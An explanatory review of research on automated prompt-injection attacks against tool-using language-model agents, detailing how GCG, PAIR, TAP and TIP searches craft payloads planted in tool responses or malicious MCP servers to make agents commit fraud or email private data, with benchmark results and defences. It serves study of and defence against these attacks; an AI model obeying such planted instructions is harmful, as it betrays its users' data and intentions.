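# Adaptive search for prompt-injection payloads against tool-using language models, and how pattern-matching filters hold up

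## How a tool-using model comes to obey text planted by an attacker

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on applications that run on large language models. An attacker plants instructions, called the payload, in a web page, an email or the output of an online service, and an AI assistant later reads them while working for somebody else. When the attack works, the assistant follows the attacker's instructions alongside its user's, or instead of them. A static attack uses a payload that is written once and never changed, while an adaptive attack uses a program to try many versions against the target and keep revising the ones that come closest to working. The simplest defence is a pattern-matching filter, which blocks text that matches a list of suspicious words or phrases.

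### One turn of an agent

The targets are agents, which are language models that call tools in a loop and read what the tools return. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, also defines agents as keeping state between turns and acting on their environment. Because an agent can act, misreading a web page can lead it to send an email or move money, whereas a chatbot would just give a bad answer.

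In an invented example, a user types, "If it's going to rain in Lisbon on Saturday, move my picnic to Sunday." The assistant has two tools, a weather service and the user's calendar. The client, the application that runs the model and connects it to tools, combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, and the user's request into one long text. From this text, the model produces a structured line that names the weather tool and gives "Lisbon" as the argument. The model cannot contact anything by itself, so the client calls the weather service and gets back a tool response giving rain, 16 degrees, and wind from the west. The client adds this response to the end of the text and runs the model again on the full text. The model then produces a call to the calendar tool, the client moves the picnic, and the model runs one last time to write a reply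 to the user. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, divides the same loop into six steps, two of them optional (looking up documents and reasoning before acting).

Suppose the weather service's answer has a free-text field for remarks, and somebody has put into it a request to add a calendar reminder to buy a certain brand of umbrella. The user didn't ask for this, but the request reaches the model by the same route as the forecast. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, describe how a formatting rule called a chat template joins the system prompt, the user's request and every tool response into a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) before each pass. Special markers show where each message starts and what kind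 it is, but nothing else separates the messages, and the model's attention mechanism, which weighs tokens against one another, runs over the whole sequence. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary programs have isolated interfaces for different inputs, whereas an agent holds trusted and untrusted text in one context.

Developers can train a model to give the system prompt and the user more authority than tool text. This helps, but it is a learned preference that may hold for one wording and fail for another. The agent also can't ignore what tools return, because the user wants those results to affect what it does next. If a user asks it to move a picnic in case of rain, for example, it has to act on the forecast. The model under attack must therefore judge by meaning whether tool text is information, such as "it will rain", or an instruction, such as "add a reminder".

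The idea of attacking a model through the text it reads goes back to Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), who introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application retrieves outside text, a stranger can steer the model without using its interface, and they likened processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and applications they had built. The planted text could sit on a public page until a search retrieved it, arrive by email, or be pasted in by a user who had been tricked.

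Indirect injection differs from jailbreaking, where users try to get prohibited content out of a model. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the action the attacker wants may be ordinary. A reminder about umbrellas, for example, breaks no content rule, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does not obviously protect against it.

### What the Model Context Protocol adds

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. The AI company Anthropic released it on 25 November 2024, and the company's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented it as a replacement for custom connections to each data source. In July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits.

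A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server gives a client, on request, a list of its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for the arguments it accepts (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). When the model picks a tool, the client sends the server a call and gets a result. Whoever runs the server writes both the description and the result, and both end up in the model's input.

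Reviewing a tool server at installation does not settle whether to trust it, because the server keeps supplying text afterwards. Shen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Threats from Model Context Protocol*, call this threat a stealthy update. A provider runs an honest weather service long enough for people to install and authorise it. Then the provider, or somebody who has broken into the server, changes what it returns. The change happens on the provider's machine, so the user has nothing new to install or approve. Luca Beurer-Kellner, writing as lbeurerkellner (2025), had earlier described a "rug pull", in which a useful tool turns malicious after gaining trust. That post dealt mainly with changes to tool descriptions, but noted that responses could change in the same way.

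The difference between the two routes matters for defence. A tool description enters the model's input before any tool runs, and it can affect how the model uses other tools, even if the model never calls the tool described. Its text is also fairly stable, so a client could compare it with a saved copy of the approved version. Shen and colleagues have their attacker leave descriptions alone because they expect audits to catch the change. Whether an audit would catch it depends on the client. In April 2025, Beurer-Kellner found that the code editor Cursor did not show users the descriptions. A tool response enters only after a call, and people expect it to vary, as a weather forecast does, so a client cannot check it against an approved copy.

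The protocol offers some protection, but much of it is advisory. Servers must sanitise their outputs, but this helps little when the attacker runs the server. Clients *should* validate results and *should* make sure a human can refuse a tool call. If the tool declares an output schema, the client can check that the temperature is a number, but a free-text field will accept any sentence. The previous edition of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), acknowledges that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles and leaves them to the people who build clients.

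How well a model resists payloads in tool responses is a poor guide to how well it resists them in tool descriptions. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models through simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, placing the same payload either in a tool's response or in its description. Gemini-3-Flash carried out the attacker's goal in 8.8% of cases when the payload was in the response and in 74.6% when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% for responses and 6.8% for descriptions. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 changed order in the ranking when the payload moved. Most models did not share Gemini-3-Flash's hidden weakness, since testing responses alone understated the worse of the two rates by a median of only 1.4 percentage points.

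### What the attacker controls and knows

Studies of automated attacks make different assumptions about the attacker, including how much the attacker controls, and their success rates are hard to compare without knowing those assumptions. In the setting that Hofer and colleagues study, the attacker can write to some content that the agent will fetch, such as the body of an email, but the tool that fetches it is not malicious. In Shen and colleagues' scenario, the attacker controls the whole server. This attacker receives the arguments of every call and can tailor each response to them, but has no access to the system prompt or the user's earlier conversation.

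Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would shift the output. This is realistic for models that anyone can download. A black-box attacker sees only outputs or outcomes. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 28 assumed black-box access and nine white-box. Some black-box attackers see much more than others, however. Hofer and colleagues let their black-box search read the agent's full reply and its tool calls after every attempt, and they assume the attacker knows the agent's tools and prompt format. An attacker operating a real weather server would normally see only the calls that reach that server. To get richer feedback, they would have to run the search on a separate copy of an agent and hope that the payload transfers,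 meaning that it also works on a model it was not optimised against.

Then there is the user's task. An attacker who knows that this user will ask about Lisbon on Saturday, and has a picnic in the calendar, can write for that one situation. One who knows only that people ask for forecasts needs a payload that works across many requests. Hofer and colleagues call these the single-task and the task-universal settings and write both as optimisation problems. Let *a* be the attacker's text, *f* the rest of the model's input, C(*f*, *a*) the input with the text embedded in it, and *y* the output the attacker wants. For a single task, the attacker looks for the *a* that maximises

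P(*y* | C(*f*, *a*)),

the probability of that output given the whole input. In the universal case the attacker maximises the sum of this quantity over a collection of example tasks, each with its own *f* and *y*, while *a* stays the same throughout. The planted text need not contain the details of every situation, because the tool descriptions and the user's data are usually in *f* already. Maximising either expression is the job of a search algorithm.

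### Measuring attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. In the Lisbon example, the attack succeeds if the calendar ends up with an umbrella reminder. A second measure, utility, is the share of legitimate user tasks the agent still completes, which in the example means moving the picnic. Both measures are needed because an agent that ignored every tool response would never add the reminder but would also never learn about the rain.

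*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is the older of two test beds that recur in this research. It combines 17 user requests, each of which needs a tool that returns outside content, with 62 attacker instructions, for a total of 1,054 cases. Thirty of the instructions aim at direct harm, such as an unwanted payment, and 32 at stealing data. Each case starts as if the agent had already made the right tool call and gives it a prepared response containing the attacker's instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent's next action is the harmful tool call. For data theft, the agent must retrieve the data and then send it to the attacker. Since no real tool is running, GPT-4 generates the response that contains the stolen data.

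Zhan and colleagues found that GPT-4, given a standard prompt for tool use, followed the planted instruction in 24% of cases, and in 47% when a stock phrase was added before the instruction to reinforce it. These figures exclude invalid outputs, such as garbled tool calls, and this can matter a lot for weak models. If a model produced 40 invalid outputs in 100 cases and followed the attacker in 15, the attack's success rate would be 15% of all cases but 25% of valid ones.

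Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead built a live environment, *AgentDojo*, which Sakib and colleagues later used. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, each with working tools and data that the agent can read and change. The agent chooses which tools to call, in chains of up to 18 calls, and meets the payload where outside text would naturally appear. At launch AgentDojo had 97 user tasks. Pairing them with the attacker goals in each setting gave 629 security cases; Hofer and colleagues put the number at over 900 by 2026.

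Every task and every attacker goal comes with a short function that inspects the environment once the agent has finished. For the Lisbon case, one function would look for the picnic on Sunday and another for the reminder. Checking the final state avoids a weakness of using a second language model to judge the transcript. That model would also read the payload, and Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an especially effective payload might hijack it along with the agent. A model judge does take less work to set up for new tasks, but checking the final state also separates agents that sent the email from agents that only wrote that they had.

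AgentDojo reports utility both without an attack and under attack. Under attack, the agent must complete the user's task without causing any of the attacker's side effects. When several attacks are available, AgentDojo sometimes counts a case as broken if *any* of them works, to imitate an attacker who can pick the best one. The resulting rate is at least as high as the rate for any single attack, so the two are not comparable.

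AgentDojo's launch results now look dated. The best models of mid-2024 solved under 66% of its tasks with no attack present. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in under 25% of cases, and adding a separate detector cut that to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they attempted it. The attacks were all generic and prewritten. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add adaptive ones. The 8% is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

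Wang and colleagues instead criticise how benchmarks measure utility. In most existing benchmarks, the user's request already specifies everything the agent should do, so a defence that discards instructions found in tool responses loses little utility. The loss would show up in requests like the picnic one, where the right action depends on what the tool returns.

### Where defenders intervene

Prompt-level defences change the text the model receives, for instance by repeating the user's request after a tool response or by marking the response as data. Filters inspect incoming text and block or flag what looks like an injection. They include pattern matchers, trained detectors (classifiers trained on examples), and perplexity filters, which reject text that a language model rates as improbable. System-level defences limit what the agent may do, regardless of what it reads, so an assistant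 asked to move a picnic might have no permission to create reminders.

The payload's location also affects how well these defences work. Sakib and colleagues found that prompt-level defences substantially reduced attacks through tool responses but left much more exposure through tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences of various kinds, and none combined high trustworthiness with high utility and low delay. Some defences that control the agent's actions used up to three times the baseline computation, or refused so early that the agent became useless for complex tasks.

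## How an automated search finds payloads

A program that searches for a payload cannot try every text an attacker could plant. A 30-token payload drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁵⁰ possible forms, nearly all of them gibberish. Search methods differ mainly in how they choose which payloads to try.

### The objective

A single-task search looks for the planted text *a* that maximises P(*y* | C(*f*, *a*)), the probability that the model produces the attacker's output *y* after reading *a* within the rest of its input, *f*. A task-universal search looks for one *a* that maximises the sum of these probabilities over its example tasks.

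Programs that can read the model's probabilities usually minimise a loss, −log P, instead. A model writes *y* one token at a time, so P is a product of many numbers below one, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum that is easier to handle. For a single task, the text with the highest probability also has the lowest loss, but for several tasks, the sum of probabilities and the average loss can rank payloads differently. Suppose payload A works with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 on three tasks, while payload B works with probability 0.5 on each. A has the higher sum, 1.81 against 1.5, but the worse average loss, about 1.6 against 0.7, because −log P rises steeply as P approaches zero. Hofer and colleagues write their universal objective as a sum of probabilities, but their gradient-based search minimises the average loss, so it tends to favour payloads like B.

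### The loop and the feedback it needs

Most of these searches run the same loop. A program proposes candidate texts, plants each one where the agent will read it, scores what the agent does, and uses the best candidates to propose new ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe a similar four-step loop as the structure behind most adaptive attacks on language models, including those where a person proposes the candidates. *MetaPI* (2026) found that the strongest recent payload optimisers treat the target as a black box and have another language model, the attacker model, write and revise the candidates. These optimisers differ in how they update, since some breed candidates as a genetic algorithm would, some show the attacker model its past results, and some retrain it.

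The loop improves payloads faster when each test returns more information. A white-box attacker can compute how every token of the payload affects the loss. Some black-box services return probabilities along with the text, so an attacker can see that a candidate raised the chance of the wanted output from 0.1% to 1%, even though the agent still behaved properly. When a service returns only text, recording just success or failure gives the search almost no guidance at the start, because every candidate fails.

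One remedy is to give partial credit. In the Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) award 0.4 points when the agent calls the tool the attacker wanted and divide the other 0.6 among the call's arguments. If the umbrella reminder needs a day, a month and an hour, an agent that calls the reminder tool with the right day and month but the wrong hour would score 0.82: 0.4 for the tool, 0.2 each for the day and the month, and 0.02 for supplying an hour at all. The attack has failed, since only scores above 0.99 count as success, but the search now has a candidate worth revising.

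Any such score approximates the attacker's goal, so a search can raise the score without getting closer to that goal. This matters a good deal in the experiments below.

### GCG: swapping tokens with gradients

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) comes from research on jailbreaking, where the user is the attacker. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) left a harmful request unchanged and appended a string of tokens that a program could change freely. The output they optimised for, *y*, was an agreeable opening that repeated the request, on the theory that a model that begins by agreeing will usually go on to comply. They didn't use a complete harmful answer because there are many possible answers and no reason to prefer one.

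The program starts from an arbitrary string and repeats these steps:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss at each adjustable position. To do this it represents a token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, holding a 1 for the token in use and 0 everywhere else. The gradient then gives an estimate, for every possible replacement, of how much the loss would change.
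2. For each position, it keeps the *k* replacements with the most promising estimates.
3. It draws a random batch of B swaps from these lists, each of which changes a single token.
4. It runs the model on all B versions, computes the true loss of each and keeps the version with the lowest.

The program has to check the true loss because a gradient is reliable only for very small changes, and replacing one token with another is a large one. The estimates still help narrow down which swaps to test. With 20 adjustable tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 possible single swaps, too many to test at every step. Nasr and colleagues give GCG's usual budget as 500 steps of 512 tests, or 256,000 runs of the target model for one 20-token string.

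An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked in nearly the same way but picked one position in advance at each step and tested replacements only there. Zou and colleagues allowed swaps anywhere in the string, which raised the number of harmful strings they could get a model to produce exactly from 25 out of 100 to 88. To find a universal string, they added up the gradients and losses over several requests. They began with one request and added the next only when the string worked on all those already included.

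These 2023 success rates are outdated, but the algorithm is still the usual starting point for white-box attacks. *Claudini* (2026) counts more than 30 methods derived from it.

### PAIR and TAP: an attacker model that rewrites

GCG's strings tend to look like noise, and finding them requires the target's weights. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) replaced the gradient with a second language model. In their method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), an attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the prompt, the answer and the verdict go back to the attacker model, which explains what it would improve and writes another prompt. The attacker model sees all the previous attempts, but the target sees only the current prompt.

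Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel and stopped each after three attempts, so PAIR used at most 90 queries per request. They found that running more conversations helped more than making each one longer. Against Vicuna, an open model of the time, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests and averaged ten queries per success. GCG used 256,000 queries per request and succeeded on 56%.

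Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) adds branching to this. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, start with a root that holds the original request and an empty conversation history. Each round then has four steps:

1. **Branch.** From every leaf of the tree, the attacker model writes *b* new prompts, using that leaf's history of attempts.
2. **Prune for topic.** An evaluator model deletes prompts that no longer ask for the original thing, before they cost a query to the target.
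3. **Query and score.** The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A 10 ends the search.
4. **Prune by score.** The program keeps the *w* highest-scoring leaves and deletes the rest.

The process stops after *d* rounds if nothing has worked. Mehrotra and colleagues used *b* = 4, *w* = 10 and *d* = 10. PAIR is the special case in which *b* = 1 and nothing is pruned, so the tree becomes a single chain of revisions.

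Branching accounts for most of TAP's success, and pruning keeps the number of queries low. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the full method succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. Without branching, it succeeded on only 48%, even though Mehrotra and colleagues repeated the search 40 times per request to make up for the smaller number of prompts. Without topic pruning, success fell to 72% and queries rose to 55.4. Pruning probably raises the success rate because the search keeps only ten prompts after each round, and off-topic prompts could otherwise take all ten places.

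In these experiments, GPT-4 was both the evaluator used in the search and the judge of which attacks had succeeded, so the search was optimising for the judgement of the same model that graded its results. Mehrotra and colleagues checked the results by hand and found a similar pattern. However, when Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with human labels on 100 answers, even GPT-4, which had the highest agreement at 88%, counted 16% of the failed attacks as successes.

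### Turning both methods on an agent

An agent is in one respect a harder target than a chatbot, because an injection has to produce a particular tool call with the correct arguments, and sometimes several calls in order, while a jailbreak needs only the right kind of text. Hofer and colleagues adapted GCG and TAP to this setting and compared them in AgentDojo.

They chose five user tasks and four attacker goals from each of AgentDojo's four settings, making 80 pairs in all. For each pair they ran every search four times from different random starting points, then tested each resulting payload six times, because an agent can behave differently on identical input. This gave 80 × 4 × 6 = 1,920 final tests for each single-task method. The main target was Qwen3-4B, a small open model whose weights GCG could use.

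The GCG search kept the statement of the attacker's goal unchanged and adjusted 30 tokens around it, testing 256 swaps at each of 800 steps. In a smaller test, the search succeeded more often when its target output was a sentence in which the agent agrees to the goal (about 13%) than when it was the tool call itself (5%). A tool call has many tokens and a strict format, and one wrong character can break it.

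Tokenisation caused another problem. The program optimises a list of tokens but has to plant a string of characters, which the agent's software may split differently. For example, the program might choose "um" and "brella" as separate tokens, while the agent's software treats "umbrella" as one. The agent then reads a different sequence of tokens from the one the program tested. Hofer and colleagues therefore rejected any swap if converting the resulting tokens to text and back changed them.

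TAP used GPT-5 as the attacker model and the smaller GPT-5-mini as the evaluator. The attacker model received each attempt's score and the agent's response. Topic pruning was dropped because it was found ineffective for injections. In the universal version, the attacker model wrote a reusable wrapper for any goal and received the wrapper's average results over 18 training pairs from three of the four settings. The fourth setting, travel, was held out to test generalisation.

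### How large the tree gets

The code came from Dreadnode's *Parley*, an open implementation of TAP that starts from several roots instead of one, so that the search is not limited to a single line of attack. Hofer and colleagues used 3 roots and a depth of 5. In each round, the attacker model writes 3 new candidates for every current node (the branching factor), and the program keeps the best 8 (the width).

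If the roots start out empty, as the root does in the original TAP, the first round produces 3 × 3 = 9 candidates. Eight survive, and each gets three successors, so the second round produces 24. The program again keeps eight, and the same thing happens in rounds three, four and five. The total is

9 + 4 × 24 = 105 candidates.

Without the limit on width, the rounds would produce 9, 27, 81, 243 and 729 candidates, or 1,089 in all. With the limit, 105 is the maximum, because the search stops early once a candidate scores well enough. The number of agent runs can be higher than the number of candidates, because the program can test a candidate several times and average the scores, and a universal search tests each one on all the training tasks.

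GCG's settings allow for 800 × 256 = 204,800 candidates, nearly 2,000 times as many as TAP's. Each TAP candidate takes more computation because three models have to run, but TAP was still faster. A single-task search took about 0.6 hours with TAP and 1.5 with GCG. A search for universal payloads took 2.4 hours with TAP and 21.9 with GCG.

### Results on Qwen3-4B

The table lists the attack success rates that Hofer and colleagues measured, including those from a second set of TAP runs in which GPT-5-mini wrote the payloads.

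| Payload | GCG | TAP, GPT-5-mini attacking | TAP, GPT-5 attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task | 23.0% | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Universal | 24.1% | 10.7% | 45.2% |

With GPT-5 as the attacker model, TAP had nearly twice GCG's success rate despite having no access to the weights. These rates are averages over all four searches, so they understate what a patient attacker could do. If only one of the four payloads for a task pair works, but it works every time, the pair contributes 25% to the average, yet an attacker who can tell which payload works has a reliable attack. Hofer (2025), in *Automated Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Agents*, the master's thesis behind the paper, reported that TAP succeeded at least once on up to 72.5% of the task pairs (58 of 80).

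The search accounts for only part of this success. On the Slack tasks, single-task TAP succeeded about 67% of the time, but stating the attacker's goal as a plain instruction worked about 25% of the time. The same instruction worked about 20% of the time on the banking tasks and almost never on the office and travel tasks, so the search made the biggest qualitative difference in those two settings. The office tasks were the only ones where universal GCG matched or beat TAP.

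Universal payloads did as well as single-task ones, which is surprising because a payload written for one situation can use everything the attacker knows about it. Hofer and colleagues suggest that optimising over varied tasks keeps the search from settling on a wording that beats similar wordings but works poorly in general. Some of the test tasks had also been in the training set, which would inflate the universal payloads' results. However, on Qwen3-4B, TAP's success fell only slightly on the travel tasks, which were not in the training set, while universal GCG's fell more. These results do not carry over directly to stronger targets. GPT-5 resisted over 95% of the attacks, and GCG's payloads mostly failed on other model families.

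#### Do gradients help?

Hofer and colleagues also ran a version of GCG that proposed replacement tokens at random instead of using the gradient. On the Slack and office tasks, it succeeded about 33% of the time, compared with 25% for ordinary GCG. They conclude that the loss changes too erratically from one string to the next for a local estimate like the gradient to help much. Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 published defences, also considered gradient methods still unreliable and recommended searching in ordinary text.

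The random version differed from GCG only in how it proposed swaps. It still used the model's probabilities to choose among them, so it was not a black-box attack. The experiment therefore shows that gradients added little, but not how much the probabilities contributed.

There is also evidence that better white-box algorithms can far outperform standard GCG. In *Claudini*, AI coding agents repeatedly rewrote and tested attack algorithms, starting from a library of existing ones. The best resulting algorithm made Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections, produce a fixed word in all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method succeeded in 82%. The agents had developed the algorithm on other models, using random target tokens. Most of the gains came from recombining and tuning known techniques. Producing one word is much easier than making an agent complete a tool call, so this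 result doesn't overturn the comparison on AgentDojo, but it suggests that GCG's 24.1% is a poor estimate of how much white-box access helps an attacker.

#### A judge that approves too much

TAP's evaluator assessed only the agent's first response and gave high scores for partial progress or a stated intention to comply. Compared with AgentDojo's own checks on Qwen3-4B, it had 100% recall, so it missed no successful attacks. Its precision was 52.3%, so nearly half of the attacks it marked as successful had failed. An agent might agree to add the umbrella reminder but then make the tool call incorrectly or not at all.

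The evaluator's overall accuracy was 53.1%. Together, the three figures imply that it rejected only about 2% of the cases in the comparison. This is probably a result of early stopping, since a search that ends when the evaluator accepts a payload will mostly return accepted payloads. The evaluator's errors do not inflate the 45.2%, which is based on AgentDojo's checks. If anything, they lowered it, because a search that stops at a false success leaves the rest of its 105 candidates untried. Hofer and colleagues point out that a more accurate evaluator could make the same tree search more effective.

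#### The attacker model matters most for universal payloads

Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attacker model raised the success rate of single-task payloads from 36.6% to 44.6%, and that of universal payloads much more, from 10.7% to 45.2%. With GPT-5-mini, universal TAP did worse than universal GCG, so the advantage of tree search over gradients in this study depends on having a strong model to write the candidates.

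Hofer and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of finding wording that works across many tasks. Refusals may explain part of it. Attacker models have their own safety training, and some refuse to write injections, which wastes part of their search budget whatever their ability. In early runs with GPT-5-mini, about 47% of the searches that found no working payload ended in an empty text or a refusal. Changes to the set-up cut this to about 23%, and GPT-5 refused less often still.

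Kurakin and colleagues found a similar effect with newer models and a different search, in which 16 attacker agents shared notes and had up to 320 tests between them. On average, the seven targets resisted all of the first 150 tests in 42.1% of 100 scenarios when Gemini 3.6 Flash ran the attack, and in 23.1% when the much stronger Gemini 4 Argon did. Smaller upgrades made little difference. Gemini 3.7 Flash did no better on average than 3.6 Flash, and 3.8 Flash lowered resistance only to 38.7%. Argon did better partly because its agents checked the shared list of best candidates more often and moved sooner to the approaches that were working.

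## Tree-structured Injection for Payloads, step by step

Tree-structured Injection for Payloads (TIP) is a tree search designed for an attacker who runs a tool server that people already use. Shen and colleagues at Fudan University published it in March 2026. The attacker wants one payload that works whatever the tool's users ask. TIP writes and tests this payload offline, on agents the attacker runs, and the server then includes it in its responses. The search branches and prunes as TAP does, but differs in how it scores candidates and how it presents past attempts to the attacker model.

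### The goal and the score

TIP's payloads are written in JSON, a text format made of named fields, which many tools use for their responses. The search maximises the task-universal objective, except that it averages over possible user requests instead of summing over example tasks. Shen and colleagues also require that the payload's perplexity, given the rest of the response, not be too high. But no step of their algorithm measures perplexity, so the search relies on the attacker model to write fluent text.

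The program uses a sample to estimate the average over all possible requests. For each candidate, it draws 20 user requests from a training set. For each request, it picks an agent at random from a pool built on three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, InternLM2.5-7B and GLM4-9B), adds the payload to the tool's response, runs the agent and checks whether the attack worked. The score is the number of successes divided by 20.

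A payload that exploits the quirks of one model is unlikely to score well when it is tested on several. Suppose a payload always works on two of the three models and never on the third. Its expected score is 0.67, and it has about a 2% chance of succeeding in at least 18 of the 20 trials.

### One round of the search

Each node of the tree holds a candidate payload, its score, and its ancestry, which is the sequence of earlier candidates that led to it. The search starts with a seed payload at the root and repeats four steps:

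1. **Branch.** For every surviving node, the attacker model, Qwen2.5-72B, writes *B* new payloads.
2. **Score.** The program tests each new payload on 20 requests.
3. **Prune.** It keeps the *K* new payloads with the highest scores and deletes the others.
4. **Stop or continue.** It stops once the best score so far reaches 0.9 for fraud or 0.8 for data theft, or after *T* rounds.

In the fraud tests, the agent's answer to the user has to recommend a link the attacker chose. In the data-theft tests, the agent has to pick out private details, such as a parcel's tracking number, and call a second tool to email them to the attacker. The threshold for data theft is presumably lower because the agent has more steps to get right.

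Shen and colleagues give no values for *B*, *K* or *T*, so this example uses invented numbers, with *B* = 3 and *K* = 2. In the first round, the attacker model writes three payloads. Each gets 20 trials, and they succeed in 2, 7 and 4 of them, for scores of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.20. The program keeps the last two. In the second round, the payload that scored 0.35 gets three successors, which score 0.30, 0.55 and 0.40. The successors of the other payload score 0.15, 0.60 and 0.25. The program keeps the two that scored 0.60 and 0.55. If one of the six payloads in the third round scores 0.95, a fraud search ends there, after 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 candidates and 15 × 20 = 300 runs of an agent.

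New payloads always replace their parents, even when the parents scored higher. The program separately saves the best payload found in any round, so it isn't lost if a later round produces worse ones.

When the attacker model works on one branch, it has no access to the others. Shen and colleagues intend this to keep the branches different. Kurakin and colleagues, by contrast, let their attacker agents share notes. Isolation does not guarantee variety in TIP, because the program ranks all the new payloads together. If the best *K* all come from one parent, the program drops every other branch.

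Three further components shape what the attacker model writes. One predicts what the tool would ordinarily return, which gives the model a context to write into. Another sets the general approach and the size of each revision. Changes are large while a payload scores below 0.5 and small once it reaches that score. The last gives the model information about any defence that stopped earlier attempts.

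### What the path history is meant to fix

Revising a payload doesn't steadily improve it. A small change of wording can undo an earlier gain, and an attacker model given only the latest failure may discard something that was working.

In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for harmless instructions that would help a model solve school mathematics problems, and found that the effects of wording can be erratic. Telling the model to think step by step gave an accuracy of 71.8%, and proposing to solve the problem together gave 60.5%, but an instruction that combined the two ideas gave only 49.4%.

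TIP therefore shows the attacker model the scored ancestors of the payload it is revising, ordered from lowest score to highest. In the invented example, a model revising the payload that scored 0.60 would also see the parent that scored 0.20, and could look for the changes that raised the score. If a path's scores had gone from 0.35 to 0.55 and then down to 0.45, the model would see the 0.55 version last. TIP also drops low-scoring paths, so the model learns mainly from attempts that partly worked.

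Yang and colleagues provide independent evidence for this design. They also listed past attempts in ascending order, and found that this produced better final instructions, and sooner, than descending or random order. They suspect that the end of the input influences a model most. Showing the scores also helped. In another test, the model wrote 50 instructions at once without feedback, and none beat the starting instruction's test accuracy of 60.8%. With feedback and eight instructions per step, the search found one with 76.3% accuracy by the fifth step.

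In TAP as Mehrotra and colleagues published it, the attacker model already sees the history of its branch, including scores. TIP reorders that history and removes weak attempts. Shen and colleagues present path history as an advantage over TAP, which they describe as using only local feedback, but this comparison can hold only for whatever version of TAP they ran.

### Results without defences

Shen and colleagues adapted four tools from the InjecAgent benchmark, two for fraud and two for data theft. They compared TIP with TAP and with fixed payloads written by people. The table gives success rates with no defence in place and the number of queries (agent runs) that each search used.

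| Tool (attacker's goal) | Fixed payloads | TAP | TAP queries | TIP | TIP queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product search (fraud) | 16.0% | 91.0% | 2,580 | 100.0% | 100 |
| Weather (fraud) | 45.0% | 90.0% | 2,480 | 100.0% | 80 |
| Travel booking (data theft) | 10.2% | 0.0% | 2,580 | 100.0% | 20 |
| Shipping (data theft) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2,580 | 95.0% | 60 |

These figures appear to be for Qwen2.5-7B, since Shen and colleagues report the other three target models separately as tests of transfer. Qwen2.5-7B was also in the pool used for scoring, so here TIP was attacking a model already used in its search. The study does not measure utility.

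#### How much searching did TIP do?

TIP did very little searching when no defence was in place. Scoring one candidate takes 20 queries, so the 20 queries used on the booking tool mean that TIP tested one payload and accepted it. The other three searches tested three, four and five payloads.

The count of 20 is also hard to reconcile with the published algorithm, which scores all *B* new payloads before checking whether to stop. If the program followed it exactly, a total of 20 would mean that *B* was 1 and the tree was a single chain. More likely, the program checked after each candidate and stopped partway through a round.

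Either way, the 100% on the booking tool reflects the quality of the attacker model's first attempt, given TIP's instructions and its prediction of the tool's normal output. Tree search, path history and pruning can't explain the result, because none of them had yet taken effect. The result still matters because the fixed payloads succeeded only 10.2% of the time on the same tool. But it suggests that these undefended tests were too easy to show what the search adds. The tests with defences needed more searching, with up to 2,560 queries for a single tool.

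#### Was TAP a fair comparison?

Shen and colleagues conclude that TIP needs an order of magnitude fewer queries than TAP. However, 13 of the 20 query counts they give for TAP, with and without defences, are 2,580, which suggests that this was TAP's query limit. If so, TAP reached the limit on the two data-theft tools because it never succeeded. On the product tool, it also used 2,580 queries but ended with a payload that worked 91% of the time. That count probably reflects the limit too, and TAP may have found the payload much earlier.

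The zeros for data theft are more surprising, because Google's researchers had already used a version of TAP to steal private data from an undefended Gemini 2.0. Their May 2025 report, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, gives success rates of 99.8% for passport numbers sent by email and 100% for passport numbers copied into a shared calendar event, on user conversations not used in the search.

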